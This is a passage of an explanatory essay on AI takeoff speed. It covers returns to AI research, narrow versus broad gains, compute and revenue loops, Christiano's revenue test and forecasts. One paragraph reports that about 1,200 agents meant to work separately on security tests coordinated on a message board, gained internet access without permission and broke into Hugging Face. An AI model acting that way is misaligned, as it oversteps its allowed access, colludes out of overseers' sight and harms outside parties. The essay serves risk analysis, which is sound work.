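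A minimum generation time limits how many generations of AI fit in a year, but not how much each one improves. With four generations a year, AI becomes 16 times as efficient if each doubles efficiency, and 10,000 times as efficient if each multiplies it by ten. So long training and testing times would rule out a takeoff in days or weeks, but not necessarily one in months. Larger improvements per generation would also give people fewer chances to notice a problem before the next system arrived.

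Ord also concludes that no estimate of *r* over a short period can settle whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on what happens at every later level of ability. A return above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but it could fall later, just as a return below 1 could rise. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, which outsiders cannot currently track.

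### Faster at AI research, slower elsewhere

An AI company could enter a feedback loop like this without its models getting much better at law or nursing. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow abilities, the ones that help find better algorithms, feed back into AI research. AI research accelerates under the same condition as before, with narrow ability $N$ in place of general capability.

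For broad ability, which helps to produce everything else, to accelerate as well, the condition needs one more term:

$$(1-\beta) + \lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,N}\,\varepsilon_{N,A} + s > 1$$

The new term, $s$, measures whether better algorithms are becoming more or less useful for broad ability. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency at first raises broad ability by 1%, but this effect shrinks by 0.3% with every further 1% gain. Then $s$ is −0.3. If the other terms add up to 1.2, AI research accelerates, but adding $s$ brings the total for broad ability down to 0.9, so its growth slows.

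There are good reasons to expect $s$ to be negative for some kinds of work. AI can test a new training method, measure the result within hours and learn from it. Chan and colleagues note that feedback in biology may be slower, noisier and more expensive. Reed's argument that AI needs practice on real problems supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in narrow abilities is the more likely kind in the near future. It could bring solutions to famous problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields stays slow.

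But the two kinds of ability may not stay separate for long. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that discovers how to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while it works. That discovery would help with almost any job. Narrow acceleration therefore stays narrow only if AI researchers, working much faster than people, don't find a general solution to the shortage of data. That seems risky to assume for more than a few years, although the solution might still need long practice in the world.

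### The slower loop through sales

Broad ability also affects AI research indirectly, because it is most of what customers pay for, and their money buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that part of this loop doesn't depend on better algorithms. A company could keep training larger models with the same methods, and sales alone could sustain an acceleration if they grew strongly enough with each improvement.

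Each cycle of this loop takes time because, as Chan and colleagues note, better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. If it takes two years to turn a sale into a working data centre, the loop can't contribute to a takeoff that lasts six months, but it could decide the outcome of one that lasts ten years.

The simulation leaves out new chips, although computing accounted for half of recent progress. If computing kept growing as before, it would directly add about half a year of progress to each year. That would hardly matter in a year that already had ten years of progress, but it would matter a lot if software had stalled. More computing would also allow more experiments, so the full effect would be larger.

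Money and local opposition both limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and they warn that AI companies could run out of money, or even "run out of GDP". If AI spending were 1% of world output and its share tripled every year, it would reach 100% in a little over four years. Its growth would have to slow long before then unless AI was making the whole economy grow much faster. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

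If AI's progress is mostly narrow, this loop weakens. A model that is much better at designing training runs but no better at drafting contracts gives most customers no reason to pay more. Investors might pay for the chips anyway if they expect broader abilities to follow, but growth would then depend on how long they are willing to wait.

### Four outcomes

Williams observes that many people hold three views together: that AI will soon speed up AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Each could be true without the next. The table separates the return to research from the return in the wider economy, which is how much improvements in AI raise output before any takeoff is over.

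| | High return in the wider economy | Low return in the wider economy |
|---|---|---|
| **High return to research** | AI improves faster and faster, and businesses benefit along the way (Christiano, Davidson) | AI races ahead inside a few companies while ordinary life changes little until late (Yudkowsky) |
| **Low return to research** | AI improves without running away, and the economy grows quickly as its use spreads (Hanson, probably Naam) | Progress fades and most businesses gain little (none of the five) |

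The table simplifies all five views. Davidson gives acceleration only about a 60% chance, and he thinks AI's abilities could take off well before its economic effects do. Hanson expects the growth to come from many teams rather than one system that improves itself. Naam's argument is mainly about research, where he finds the feedback far too weak. If he belongs on either side, it is the left, because he accepts that large numbers of agents can solve many problems sooner.

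Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mostly about the economy. In his reply to Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its usual trend until AI suddenly ends the world. He thinks rules and habits keep weaker AI from having much effect. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time, because most of the remaining time goes to approval.

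Christiano expects weaker versions of a powerful technology to come first and to have large effects themselves. Yudkowsky objects that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may not have even 10% of the impact. He points out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies try to make a profit from AI at every stage. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the technology will be profitable at every stage.

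### Christiano's revenue test

Christiano later proposed testing the disagreement by how much general AI systems earn before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff is slow, they should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. If it is fast, they should be earning less, but it is hard to say how much less. Christiano suggested treating every tenfold range between $10 million and $10 trillion as equally likely.

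On that assumption, every tenfold rise in revenue without a takeoff rules out another sixth of the original possibilities for a fast takeoff. A third are ruled out once revenue reaches $1 billion a year, and two thirds once it reaches $100 billion. Azeem Azhar estimates that worldwide spending on generative AI was $110 billion in the year to June 2026, just above the second figure. Someone who initially thought fast and slow takeoff were equally likely should now give fast takeoff about a 25% chance.

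The test is weak because a fast takeoff is compatible with a wide range of revenue from earlier AI. A critic replied that believing in a fast takeoff doesn't require any particular view about that revenue, just as the law of conservation of energy can't be used to predict how quickly a radioactive substance decays. Someone could always have expected AI to become about as valuable as the internet before a sudden jump. The $110 billion wouldn't surprise them, so the test hasn't yet produced evidence for or against their view.

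If spending on AI kept tripling every year, it would reach about $1 trillion a year in mid-2028 and $10 trillion in mid-2030. An intelligence explosion in 2028 would therefore happen while revenue was still far below what Christiano's slow takeoff requires. If revenue reached $10 trillion a year without an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky's expectation of little economic effect beforehand would be clearly wrong.

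The test works best for broad ability. A company that kept its strongest models for its own research could accelerate in a narrow area with little change in revenue, so outsiders watching sales would miss it.

### Danger without an explosion

Smith (2026) argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that AI safety discussions focus too much on whether AI will start to improve itself and whether companies should slow down to prevent it. He suspects this is the wrong way to think about the danger.

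Some recent evidence supports him. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, communicated on a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This happened in July 2026, when, by the best available estimates, AI research was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. An AI that is able and willing to cause harm is no less dangerous to its victims if its abilities took ten years to develop rather than one.

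Takeoff speed affects how well people can respond to new dangers. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. If ten years of progress took one year, vaccine makers would have a tenth of the time to prepare for each new threat. A fast takeoff could also turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. By slowing takeoff, diminishing returns would make some dangers easier to manage, but they wouldn't remove the ones that already exist.

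### What forecasters expect

Forecasts are weaker evidence than measurements because forecasters rely on much the same data and often don't say how they weigh it. They are still useful for showing which assumptions lead to which dates.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is one of the faster forecasts. It puts about 13 months between AI that codes as well as the best people and AI that is superintelligent in every field. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of a faster transition. They note that *AI 2027* relies less on estimates of *r* than on judgements of how long human researchers would need to build such systems without AI's help.

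Ege Erdil, who helped estimate *r* for computer chess, is more cautious. Davidson and Houlden note that in 2025 he and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, or just over three doublings. That view implies that the return to research falls quickly when computing power doesn't grow, so most of the remaining progress depends on the slower loop in which sales fund more chips.

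Cunningham and colleagues cite two other forecasts. In August 2025, METR asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how likely it was that effective computing would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark's forecast requires no assumption about *r*, because an AI could build its successor alone even if each generation took longer than the last.
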